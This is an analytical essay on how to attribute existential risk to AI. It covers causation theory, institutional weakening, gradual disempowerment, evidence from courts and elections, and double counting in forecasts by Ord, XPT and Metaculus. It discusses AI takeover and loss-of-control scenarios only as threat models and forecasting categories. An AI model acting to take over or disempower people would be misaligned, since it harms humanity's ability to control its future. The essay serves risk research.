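Saying that AI caused a famine may seem odd when it did nothing to the crops. Ned Hall argued that people use the word "cause" for two relations. One is production, where a connected process leads from cause to effect, as when a match lights a fire. The other is dependence, which the but-for test detects. Suppose a match sets fire to a house that firefighters would have saved if a vandal had not cut their hoses. The match produced the fire, but the loss of the house also depended on the vandal. Philosophers call this double prevention, because the vandal prevented the firefighters from preventing the loss.

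In the institutions case, AI's role is like that of the vandal who damaged the hoses, but without any intention to cause harm. Someone who thinks that only production is real causation would say that AI did not cause the collapse. But anyone trying to prevent the next collapse needs to know about dependence, because repairing the hoses would save houses whether or not the vandal counts as a cause of the damage.

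Part of the weakening also consists of omissions. Nobody replaced the staff who left or checked whether the emergency services could work without their software. Countless people failed to do these things, just as the Queen failed to water the gardener's flowers, but it was the managers' job. Most people would therefore blame the managers before the company that sold the software, unless the company had hidden the software's faults or promised that it could replace the staff. So AI could have made the difference between a shortage and a collapse even if most of the blame belonged to people who had never built an AI system.

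### When no single decision makes a difference

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. This seemed safe for a long time. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. Eventually reserves were too low for the system to absorb a shock.

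AI could weaken institutions in the same way. Suppose public bodies make 1,000 separate decisions to use AI, and the chance of collapse after a shock jumps from 2% to 12% at the 600th. Once all 1,000 are in place, reversing any one would leave the chance at 12%, because 999 would remain. The increase in risk is therefore overdetermined, since each decision fails the but-for test although the 1,000 together pass it.

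It doesn't follow that each decision was harmless when somebody made it. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from the first decision to the thousandth, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that crosses it:

1/1,000 × 10 percentage points = 0.01 percentage points

On average, then, each decision adds as much risk as it would if the danger rose smoothly.

Vredenburgh thinks the threshold is probably vague as well as unknown. This is a problem for the precautionary principle, which is roughly that governments should avoid policies with a substantial chance of very serious harm. A regulator who considers one hospital's new software sees a clear benefit and almost no risk, and approves it, but one who considers all 1,000 decisions together might stop them. The principle doesn't specify which to consider, so two regulators could apply it correctly and disagree.

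Regulators might avoid this problem by setting a limit on the total, for example by requiring every emergency service to keep enough trained staff to work without AI. They could also copy the stress tests central banks introduced after the financial crisis to check whether banks could survive a shock.

### When losing control is the catastrophe

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process that could look much like the institutions case for many years but doesn't require a disaster at the end. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because people do the work that governments and economies need. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.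 If AI did most of the work, including the work of the police and the army, every government might end up in a similar position.

Competition would push companies and governments to replace people even if many of them disliked the result, because those that refused would fall behind. Fixing one problem could also make another worse. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost their wages, they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

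In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain well off but lose their influence over the economy and government. In the more extreme one, people can no longer afford basics such as food because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Even the milder outcome would be an existential catastrophe if the loss of influence were permanent.

Gradual disempowerment, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, differs from the institutions case because it doesn't require a shock. If harvests were always good, the weakened institutions would never be tested and there would be no collapse, but people would still lose control through gradual disempowerment. The widespread use of AI is therefore an existential risk factor in the institutions case and a direct risk in gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment also differs from the takeover case, because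 every AI system might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

AI easily meets the but-for test here, since people lose influence because AI systems have taken over their roles. The proximate-cause test works badly, because there may be no last decision and no clear moment when the loss becomes permanent. McCaslin and colleagues' one-year limit would also have no obvious date to count back from.

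The two processes are easy to confuse. Chin puts both in a category called gradual loss of control. The description includes a critical event that triggers the catastrophe, but the example follows Kulveit and colleagues, with AI taking people's jobs until they can't afford to live. Someone estimating the risk for this category would not know whether to multiply by the chance of a critical event.

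People can also hand work to AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to make the important decisions, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment is existential only if people lose every realistic way to regain control.

### What researchers have measured

American courts provide some of the clearest numbers. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. For years, people represented themselves in about 11% of these cases, but in the 2025 fiscal year they did so in 16.8%. 404 Media's *people using ai to represent themselves in court are clogging the system* reports that these cases also contain more motions, which means more work for judges.

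*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer, from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. In two types of case where the rise was especially large, 13.9% of the complaints that didn't use a standard form showed signs of AI writing. People might benefit if AI helped them bring good claims they couldn't afford to bring before. But another version of the study, *Artificial Access to Justice* (2026), found no evidence that they won more often, and courts were more likely to dismiss the complaints that seemed to involve AI.

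The usual formula would attribute (16.94 − 11.33)/16.94, or about a third, of these self-represented cases to AI, but it assumes that nothing else changed, and other things did. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts says the research doesn't prove that people would not have filed without AI. Money troubles can also lead people to go to court without a lawyer, and self-represented filings rose nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the Great Recession. Signs of AI writing in a complaint don't show that AI caused the filing, because the person might have written it without a chatbot.

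Elections have produced less evidence of harm than many people feared. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party made 90% of them. Javaid reports that the advertisements failed to change votes (2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Republicans lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. These results don't prove that the advertisements had no effect, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. Bode and Groome say that basic questions about how effective AI is remain open (2026, *What We Now Know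 About AI and Elections*).

Experiments on persuasion have found effects in both directions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning before a conversation made people harder for a chatbot to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people were also harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was politically biased. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that chatbots reduced polarization when they contradicted people's expectations about political opponents. These results support Jedlička's point that some feedback limits the damage.

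Test results for chatbots were also mixed. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that popular chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Ahmed also describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories, and got real news outlets to publish their work. This is a small but direct example of AI-written stories getting past newsrooms' checks.

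*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they might distort individual users' beliefs or lead users to hand over decisions that reflect their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users gave conversations with these problems better ratings than average, so a company that trained its models to please users could make these problems worse.

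Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone with satellite navigation can manage without knowing how to steer by the stars. That is reasonable for an individual on an ordinary day, but an emergency service has to be ready for satellite failures.

None of these studies estimates figures like the 2% and 12% in the example, which describe what happens after a shock. Courts could still keep order in a famine despite getting slower every year, and an ambulance service that had been getting faster could stop working on the day its software failed. It would be more informative to switch off the AI systems during emergency exercises and compare the results with those from exercises held before the service adopted them.

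### Is every social change a risk factor?

Ord's worry that people can call almost anything a risk factor is especially serious here. Television, cheap air travel and cuts to school budgets have all changed institutions too, and it is easy to imagine how any of them might turn a future crisis into a collapse.

Part of the reply is that some risk factors are much larger than others. Suppose the closure of local newspapers raises the chance of collapse after a shock from 2% to 2.01%. The closures are a risk factor by Ord's measure, but they add only 0.001 percentage points of risk per decade, a thousandth of what the weakening adds in the example. People can accept that newspapers matter and still work on something else first.

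A claim about AI also needs a mechanism, which should name an institution, what it does in a disaster, how AI would stop it from doing so, and why nobody else could step in. Each step needs its own evidence. For the federal courts, there is good evidence of more work for judges, but many more steps lie between slow lawsuits and an uncontrolled famine. There are far fewer steps if every ambulance dispatcher in a country uses the same company's AI system, because one failure could stop them all at once. Investigators could find out fairly quickly whether the staff could take over.

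Requiring firm evidence of the size of AI's effect on institutions before doing anything would also be risky. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that slow harms get less attention than dramatic catastrophes because they are harder to see, although it offers its scenario only as an illustration. Vredenburgh's banks also looked safe until shortly before they failed. A plausible mechanism is enough to justify an inexpensive test, such as an emergency exercise without AI, but ranking the effect alongside nuclear war or engineered pandemics would require evidence of how large it is.

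## Double counting when separate risk estimates are added

A pandemic that attackers start with a chatbot's help is both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic. Anyone who adds an estimate of AI risk to one of pandemic risk needs to know whether each includes such cases, but forecasters often don't explain this.

### A thousand futures

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, of which 100 end in existential catastrophe:

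| What happens | Futures |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, with no other hazard involved | 40 |
| Pandemic that needed AI's help | 20 |
| Pandemic that needed no help from AI | 10 |
| Nuclear war that needed AI to escalate it | 15 |
| Nuclear war that needed no AI | 15 |

The risk of existential catastrophe is therefore 10%. Suppose one team studies AI, another studies pandemics and a third studies nuclear war. All three know exactly what happens in every future, but they can use different rules for counting the 35 futures that involve both AI and another hazard.

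| Rule for the shared cases | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every team counts them | 7.5% | 3% | 3% | 13.5% |
| Every team leaves them to another team | 4% | 1% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Only the AI team counts them | 7.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 10% |
| Only the other two teams count them | 4% | 3% | 3% | 10% |

The first sum is 3.5 percentage points too high because the shared cases appear twice, and the second is 3.5 points too low because they don't appear. The last two rows give the right total, but AI makes up 75% of the risk in one and 40% in the other. The teams could therefore agree on the total and on every fact about the futures but still disagree about AI's share of the risk.

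Someone who knows the size of the overlap can subtract it. In the first row, 13.5% − 2% − 1.5% = 10%. An unknown overlap still has a limit, because two estimates can't share more risk than the smaller one contains. For example, the pandemic team's 3% can include at most 3 points that the AI team has also counted. The estimates don't limit how much risk the teams could have left out, so a reader who sees only 4%, 1% and 1.5% can't tell whether the omissions total 3.5 points or 35.

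The two errors can also cancel out. If the AI and pandemic teams both count the shared pandemics, while the AI and nuclear teams both leave out the shared wars, their estimates are 6%, 3% and 1.5%. The sum is 10.5%, which is close to the true total even though all 35 shared cases are counted either twice or not at all.

Applying different rules to different risks can change which one looks largest. If there were 20 takeovers instead of 40, the AI team would report 2% without the shared cases and 5.5% with them, and the pandemic team would report 1% without them and 3% with them. A funder who compared the narrow estimate for AI (2%) with the broad one for pandemics (3%) would rank pandemics as the larger risk, although AI is larger when either rule is applied to both.

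### Why the shares can exceed 100%

The numbers in the first row are correct. If AI prevents none of the catastrophes, then 75 of the 100 would not have happened without it. Thirty would not have happened without dangerous pathogens, and 30 without nuclear weapons. Epidemiologists call each of these shares an attributable fraction, and the three fractions sum to 135%.

The sum exceeds 100% for the same reason that the deaths due to smoking and asbestos added up to more than the number of workers who died. As the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained in *Causes* (1976), a case of disease that needed several conditions counts toward the attributable fraction of each one. A standard example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which a substance in ordinary food can cause brain damage. All of this damage is attributable to the person's genes, and all of it is also attributable to their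 diet.

The sum has no upper limit, even though no single fraction can exceed 100%. If all 30 nuclear wars also required a rivalry between great powers, we could add another 30% for that rivalry and reach 165% without changing the futures.

In *The Causes of Cancer* (1981), Richard Doll and Richard Peto estimated the share of cancer deaths due to tobacco, diet and other causes, and their best estimates added up to nearly 100%. They recognized that one case could have several causes, which would allow the shares to total more than 100%, but they treated this as an anomaly. Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland replied in 2005 that it was not an anomaly, and that the sum would keep growing as researchers discovered more causes. Anyone who argues that AI can't account for much existential risk because other hazards already account for most of it is wrongly assuming that the shares can't total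 more than 100%.

The fractions can also add up to less than 100%. Each of the five companies whose chatbots could give attackers the same help has an attributable fraction of zero, because attackers could still use the other four chatbots. A sum above 100% therefore suggests that some causes led to harm only in combination, while a sum below 100% may mean that some could have replaced others.

### When one catastrophe prevents another

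Risk estimates can overlap even when the hazards are independent. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 futures, a nuclear war permanently ends civilization in 2040, and that in 200 of the 1,000, an AI takeover would happen in 2070 if civilization survived until then. On average, 20 futures are in both groups. In those 20, the war leaves nobody to build the AI system, so adding the two estimates gives 300 catastrophes when only 280 would occur.

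Forecasters could reasonably report three different pairs of numbers:

| What the forecaster estimates | Nuclear war | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the catastrophe if nothing else comes first | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that it actually happens | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| Fall in the total risk if the hazard were removed | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Only the second pair adds up to the true total. The third adds up to less because preventing all 100 wars would save civilization in only 80 futures. In the other 20, civilization would avoid the war but later fall to the AI takeover. This is another case of preemption, except that the second cause would act thirty years later instead of an hour later.

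Specialists often produce the first kind of estimate unintentionally, by imagining a century in which only their own hazard can end the world. The error is small if the risks are small. Two independent risks of 3% overlap by only 0.09 percentage points. The error is much larger for someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of ending civilization by 2040, because that leaves at most a 50% chance that civilization survives to face the catastrophes other specialists expect after that date.

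### Ord's table

The best-known set of estimates that covers every major hazard comes from Ord. Michael Aird, a researcher who collected published estimates of existential risk, recorded most of Ord's figures in a database that Aird last updated in May 2020. They cover the hundred years to 2120:

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
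| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The separate risks add up to about 19%, but 1 in 6 is 16.7%. If the risks were independent, the total would be

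1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × …) ≈ 17.8%

so catastrophes that prevent one another could explain about half of the difference. It would be a mistake to look for double counting in the other half. Ord says that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI alone means anything from about 3% to 30%.

The larger uncertainty is about what the AI figure covers. In *The Precipice*, Ord doesn't define "unaligned AI" precisely. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, lists five things it might include:

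- AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want
- systems that are trying, but make a catastrophic mistake
- systems that obey operators with harmful aims
- systems that follow what people think they value, when their true values are different
- systems with no aims of their own that make the world more dangerous, for example by destabilizing nuclear strategy

Ord mainly discusses the first, the takeover case. But he also mentions a gradual handover of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, and Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 estimate includes them. It might cover everything on the list, or only some of these dangers, either because Ord considers the rest negligible or because he didn't estimate them. Aird doubts that Ord thought the others negligible, since Ord's table includes a risk as small as 1 in a billion (exploding stars).

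The pandemic case involves the third danger on the list, and the war case seems closest to the fifth. On Ord's numbers, pandemics counted under both headings could make up as much as a third of the AI figure, but nuclear wars at most a hundredth. Double counting is therefore mainly a concern for pandemics and almost negligible for nuclear war.

If Ord did leave out some AI dangers, the omission could be much larger. Aird tentatively thinks each of the first four dangers could contribute substantially to existential risk, and is less sure about the fifth. If Ord's 1 in 10 covers only the first, Aird would consider the existential risk from AI even higher than that.

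Other rows have unclear boundaries too. The "other human-made risks" row includes permanent dystopias, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how AI surveillance could sustain one. Ord could have counted the institutions case under AI, under unforeseen risks or, because bad harvests set off the collapse, under climate change.

Ord's separate estimate for climate change as a risk factor doesn't belong in the table, because the other rows already include the catastrophes that climate change makes more likely, and adding it would count them twice. It is also unclear whether Ord's 0.1% to 1% means percentage points or a share of the total risk. Aird reads it as percentage points, because Ord also described climate change as a bigger danger as a risk factor than as a direct risk. If Ord meant a share of the total risk, the effect would be one sixth as large.

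Disagreements about risk can look larger than they are when estimates cover different scenarios. James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of *The Precipice*, put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. But according to Aird, Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe and left out misuse and competition between powerful AI systems. This may explain part of the gap, but nobody could say how much without knowing what Ord included.

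### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, known as XPT, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast a range of disasters, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The institute counted a fall in the human population to below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of people within five years as a catastrophe. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100:

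| Hazard | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Pathogens, engineered and natural | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of these medians | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, asked as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The separate extinction risks add up to less than half of the total. It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters saw another 0.53% risk from hazards that weren't on the list, or that they had left AI-assisted pandemics and wars out of every category. But medians don't have to add up, even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Three invented forecasters show why:

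| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Second | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Third | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

Each forecaster's estimates for the three hazards add up to that forecaster's total. But the medians for the hazards sum to 0.3%, less than a tenth of the median total. This is because each forecaster is worried about a different hazard, so each hazard gets only one high estimate, which has little effect on the median.

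The medians can also sum to more than the total. Suppose each forecaster gives 1% to two of the hazards and 0% to the third, but they disagree about which one is harmless. Each forecaster's total is 2%, but the median for each hazard is 1%, so the medians sum to 3%. The sum of the medians can therefore exceed the total without any double counting, or fall below it without any omission.

Mean risks from individual hazards add up to the mean total risk if the same people answer every question consistently and treat the hazards as separate. Among the tournament's superforecasters and experts together, leaving out answers of exactly zero, the median yearly extinction risks from AI, nuclear war and natural hazards other than disease sum to about half the median total, while the mean risks sum to about 90% of the mean total. So most of the gap between the summed medians and the median total probably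 arises because medians don't generally add up, and relatively little of it comes from missing hazards.

This doesn't rule out double counting. A forecaster who counted AI-assisted wars twice and left out some other danger could still have estimates that summed to the right total. A few people with extreme views can also change the means a lot.

The figures for pathogens are also weaker because participants gave them without the months of discussion that went into the other forecasts. The institute's funders feared that public discussion of engineered pathogens might give someone dangerous ideas, so the questions about them were left out of the main tournament and asked in a survey afterwards.

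The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 6%. That figure comes from experts in several fields, but the 3% median for AI comes only from the AI experts, so subtracting 3% from 6% wouldn't give any group's estimate of the risk from everything except AI.

Each team summarized the arguments behind its AI forecasts, and these summaries reveal more about overlap than the sums do. Many forecasters on one team mentioned an AI system developing or releasing a "super pathogen", by accident or on purpose. Another team listed AI used in areas that were already dangerous, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens. A member of a third team thought the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was growing, because armed forces adopt technology they don't fully understand. So at least some forecasters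 treated the shared cases as AI risk. If they also included these cases in their forecasts for nuclear war and pathogens, they counted them twice, but the AI summaries don't show whether they did.

The scoring system gave forecasters little reason to settle the matter. Nobody will be able to check forecasts about 2100 for many decades, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would answer. If everyone on a team counted AI-escalated wars in two categories, a member who noticed the problem would have no incentive to correct it.

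### What forecasters mean by "caused by AI"

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), an early study, shows how a question can prevent one kind of double counting. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely it was to have happened in each of several ways, including a superintelligent system taking over, a gradual loss of control, a war and deliberate misuse.

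The war scenario included a but-for test. It covered a war between humans that would not have led to catastrophe without developments in AI, even if people's deliberate actions were the proximate cause. The misuse scenario excluded misuse during such a war, so a respondent could not put the same event in both categories. The war case and the pandemic case would both clearly count, the latter as misuse. Respondents disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and most had little confidence in their own answers.

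These definitions prevent overlap between different kinds of AI catastrophe, but not overlap with other hazards, because the same war could count both in this survey and in someone else's forecast of nuclear war.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, took a similar approach in 2023 with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. By the end of the project, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, compared with 0.12% for the median sceptic. The researchers also asked about the next thousand years, using outcomes worded so that only one could happen. These included extinction that AI caused intentionally, unintentionally or through human misuse, as well as severe losses of population or wellbeing. The two groups were much closer on the chance that one of these would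 happen, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so each person's probabilities for them could be added. But the 30% total includes outcomes less severe than existential catastrophe and covers a thousand years, so it is not an estimate of the same risk as the sceptics' 0.12%.

Most forecasting questions are worded less carefully. XPT forecasters estimated the chance that AI "will cause" human extinction or a population below 5,000. McCaslin and colleagues later used the same population threshold but required AI to be "a proximate cause". Because that wording allows for several proximate causes, the same event can also count as extinction due to a pathogen. Requiring AI to be *the* proximate cause would prevent this overlap, but judges would have to pick a single cause for every event, a choice Mill thought had no scientific basis.

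The Metaculus question about global catastrophes requires "an artificial intelligence failure-mode". This wording could include the war, in which the warning tool fails, but leave out the pandemic, even though AI was necessary for both. In the pandemic case, a chatbot with no safeguards might do exactly what its users asked, so it isn't obvious that anything has failed.

Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts with play money, hosted a much stricter question, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* It excludes deaths that result from human decisions in which AI was only a tool, as in a war, so neither the war case nor the pandemic case would count. It also requires that the AI system's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions, and excludes incidents where they knew the risks and ignored them.

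That last condition could exclude a takeover. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If an Anthropic model killed a million people tomorrow, someone could argue that the deaths don't count because the company knew the risks and went ahead anyway. This argument becomes stronger as developers discuss the danger more openly.

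In June 2025, a user of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site proposed the question *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* without explaining what "cause" meant. A commenter suggested thinking about particular classes of disaster instead, including ones with both human and natural causes.

Applied to two of the cases, these wordings give different results:

| Forecast | Causal wording | Pandemic case | War case |
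|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | War needs AI; misuse is a separate category | Counts | Counts |
| XPT | AI "will cause" it | Unclear | Unclear |
| McCaslin and colleagues | AI is "a proximate cause" | Probably counts | Probably counts |
| Metaculus | Due to an AI "failure-mode" | Doubtful | Probably counts |
| Manifold | Rogue AI, not a tool in human decisions | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

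The table assumes that both events are severe enough to meet each forecast's threshold. Both would probably also fall within McCaslin and colleagues' one-year limit.

Recent public debate has mostly relied on single numbers that don't answer a precisely stated question. People in the field often give their "p(doom)", a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people mean extinction by this, while others include the collapse of civilization. It is just as unclear which causes are included. Hubinger's figure is clearer than most about the outcome and the period, but anyone adding it to an estimate for pandemics would still need to know whether it already included pandemics started by attackers who used a chatbot.

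The estimated risk from AI sometimes even exceeds the estimated risk from all causes. On Metaculus, a question by the user lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, had a forecast of 2% in October 2025. An older question by jzima (2017), about human extinction by 2100 from any cause, stood at 1% a month later. The two forecasts are compatible, because an AI-caused fall to 4,000 people would count for the first question but not the second. But the AI forecast is more likely higher because different people answered the two questions.

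A sum that happens to match the total can mislead in the same way. A reader of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* noticed that the Metaculus forecasts for separate catastrophes added up to about 14%, which the reader understood to be the total as well, and asked whether this left no room for unknown dangers. Others replied that different people had forecast each question, so the comparison couldn't support that conclusion, and that the forecast for catastrophe from any cause was above 14%. The post also contains an error unrelated to forecasters' definitions. It gives AI a 3.39% chance of causing near extinction by 2100, but puts the total from all causes at about 1.9%. The author had updated the separate figures in 2023 and apparently forgot to update the total.

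### Are the numbers good enough for overlap to matter?

Some critics would say that care over double counting is wasted because the estimates are little better than guesses, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this case in detail. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts. Neither method works for extinction from AI, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has a reliable theory of it. Forecasters therefore rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the extinction risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

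A good record on other questions also cannot show whom to trust. The essay describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports anything below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster had the better score. A forecaster could exaggerate small risks a thousandfold and still have an excellent record on elections and wars.

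Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, accept part of this criticism. They report that four months of discussion in the XPT barely changed either side's views, and acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict unprecedented events. They still think such tournaments could inform important debates.

The critics have a strong point when the goal is to estimate total risk. Even if the estimates overlap completely, adding two of them at most doubles the correct total, and adding three at most triples it. In the example of 1,000 futures, the lowest and highest sums differ by a factor of about two, which is small compared with a hundredfold disagreement about AI. Correcting Ord's total or the tournament's for double counting would suggest a precision that neither has.

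Some decisions hardly depend on the size of the risk either. When participants in XPT said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. They did so even though their estimates of AI's extinction risk differed by a factor of about eight. (Hadshar notes one exception among the spending questions. When superforecasters imagined starting from nothing with $50 billion, they gave slightly more to nuclear risk in the final survey.)

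But the objection doesn't apply equally to every use of the numbers. Errors that affect all of one person's estimates in the same way don't change how that person ranks hazards, but a change in what counts as AI risk can reverse the ranking. The ranking reversed in the version of the example with 20 takeovers, even though the teams knew all the facts. A funder who rejects numerical forecasts still has to decide whether an AI programme or a biosecurity programme should pay for work on chatbots that help attackers.

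Forecasters can also fix the problem of scope without making their probabilities more accurate. Someone who doesn't know whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 10% can still say whether that risk includes an engineered pandemic that required a chatbot's help. If AI researchers and biosecurity specialists each assume that the other group is studying such pandemics, they can discover the gap by comparing their lists of scenarios before estimating any probabilities.

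## Ways of dividing shared risk

In the thousand imagined futures, 35 of the 100 catastrophes need both AI and another hazard. Anyone who wants a single figure for each hazard has to decide where those 35 belong. Here are five rules for doing so, applied to the same futures:

| Rule | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign each catastrophe to its final mechanism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
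| Assign it to whatever started the sequence | 7.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 10% |
| List shared catastrophes separately | 4% | 1% | 1.5% | 10%, including 3.5% shared |
| Use the Shapley value | 5.75% | 2% | 2.25% | 10% |
| Report how much risk would go if the hazard went | 7.5% | 3% | 3% | Not meant to be added |

### Final mechanisms and starting points

One way to divide shared risk is to classify each catastrophe by its final mechanism, which is usually the easiest thing to establish. Each catastrophe is counted only once, so the total is correct. The figures are also useful to people who prepare for disasters. If 3% of futures end in a pandemic, for example, people planning a vaccine programme need to know that figure, however the pandemic starts.

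The same figures would mislead someone deciding how much to spend on AI safety. The figure for AI is 4%, although 7.5% of futures end in a catastrophe that would not have happened without AI. Better safeguards on chatbots would lower only the pandemic figure. If half of the 40 takeovers instead ended with an AI system releasing a virus, the AI figure would fall to 2% and the pandemic figure would rise to 5%.

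Even if each case is counted under only one heading, the sum can be wrong if people report shares instead of percentage points. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that never affect the same worker. A standard formula attributes 16.7% of cancers to one exposure and 37.5% to the other, which adds up to 54%, but together they account for only 44%. The sum is too high because the total used to calculate each share omits the extra cancers caused by the other exposure. An AI researcher who ignored every other hazard would make an extreme version of this mistake and conclude that AI accounts for 100% of existential risk.

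Assigning each catastrophe to whatever started it follows the rule for death certificates. The result again depends on which causes can be listed. If the list includes only AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons, AI comes first in all 35 shared cases and gets 7.5%. If it also includes murderous intentions and quarrels between states, those come first and AI falls back to 4%. The rule helps people look for early chances to prevent a disaster, but it is a poor guide to blame, since whoever acted first may have known the least about what would follow.

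Epidemiologists have a more formal version. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, divide the total attributable to several risk factors according to the order in which the factors act. The first two rows of the table differ only in the order of counting. In the thousand futures, counting AI first gives 7.5%, 1% and 1.5%, while counting it last gives 4%, 3% and 3%.

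Both rules fail in the institutions case. The final mechanism is hunger and the first event is bad harvests, so neither rule assigns any of the risk to AI, even if the harvests would have done little harm without it.

### A grid with the shared cases left whole

A grid avoids the choice by showing AI's role and the hazard separately:

| | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons | No other hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
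| AI needed | 2% | 1.5% | 4% | 7.5% |
| AI not needed | 1% | 1.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Total | 3% | 3% | 4% | 10% |

A reader can recover most of the other answers from this table. The bottom row assigns cases by final mechanism, and the right-hand column shows how much risk depends on AI. The table also shows a funder that AI-assisted pandemics are a 2% risk. Using the table is the safest of the five rules for adding up risks and choosing priorities.

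A grid is less convenient for anyone who wants one number for AI. A journalist could quote 4% or 7.5% from the same table, and both would be accurate. A grid also doesn't assign blame, and it grows quickly as people add distinctions. Chin describes AI risks along seven dimensions, such as whether the harm is intentional and whether humans, AI or both together cause it. Combining their categories would make a grid with 192 cells, too many for anyone to give each a sensible probability.

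### What Chin's model counts as AI risk

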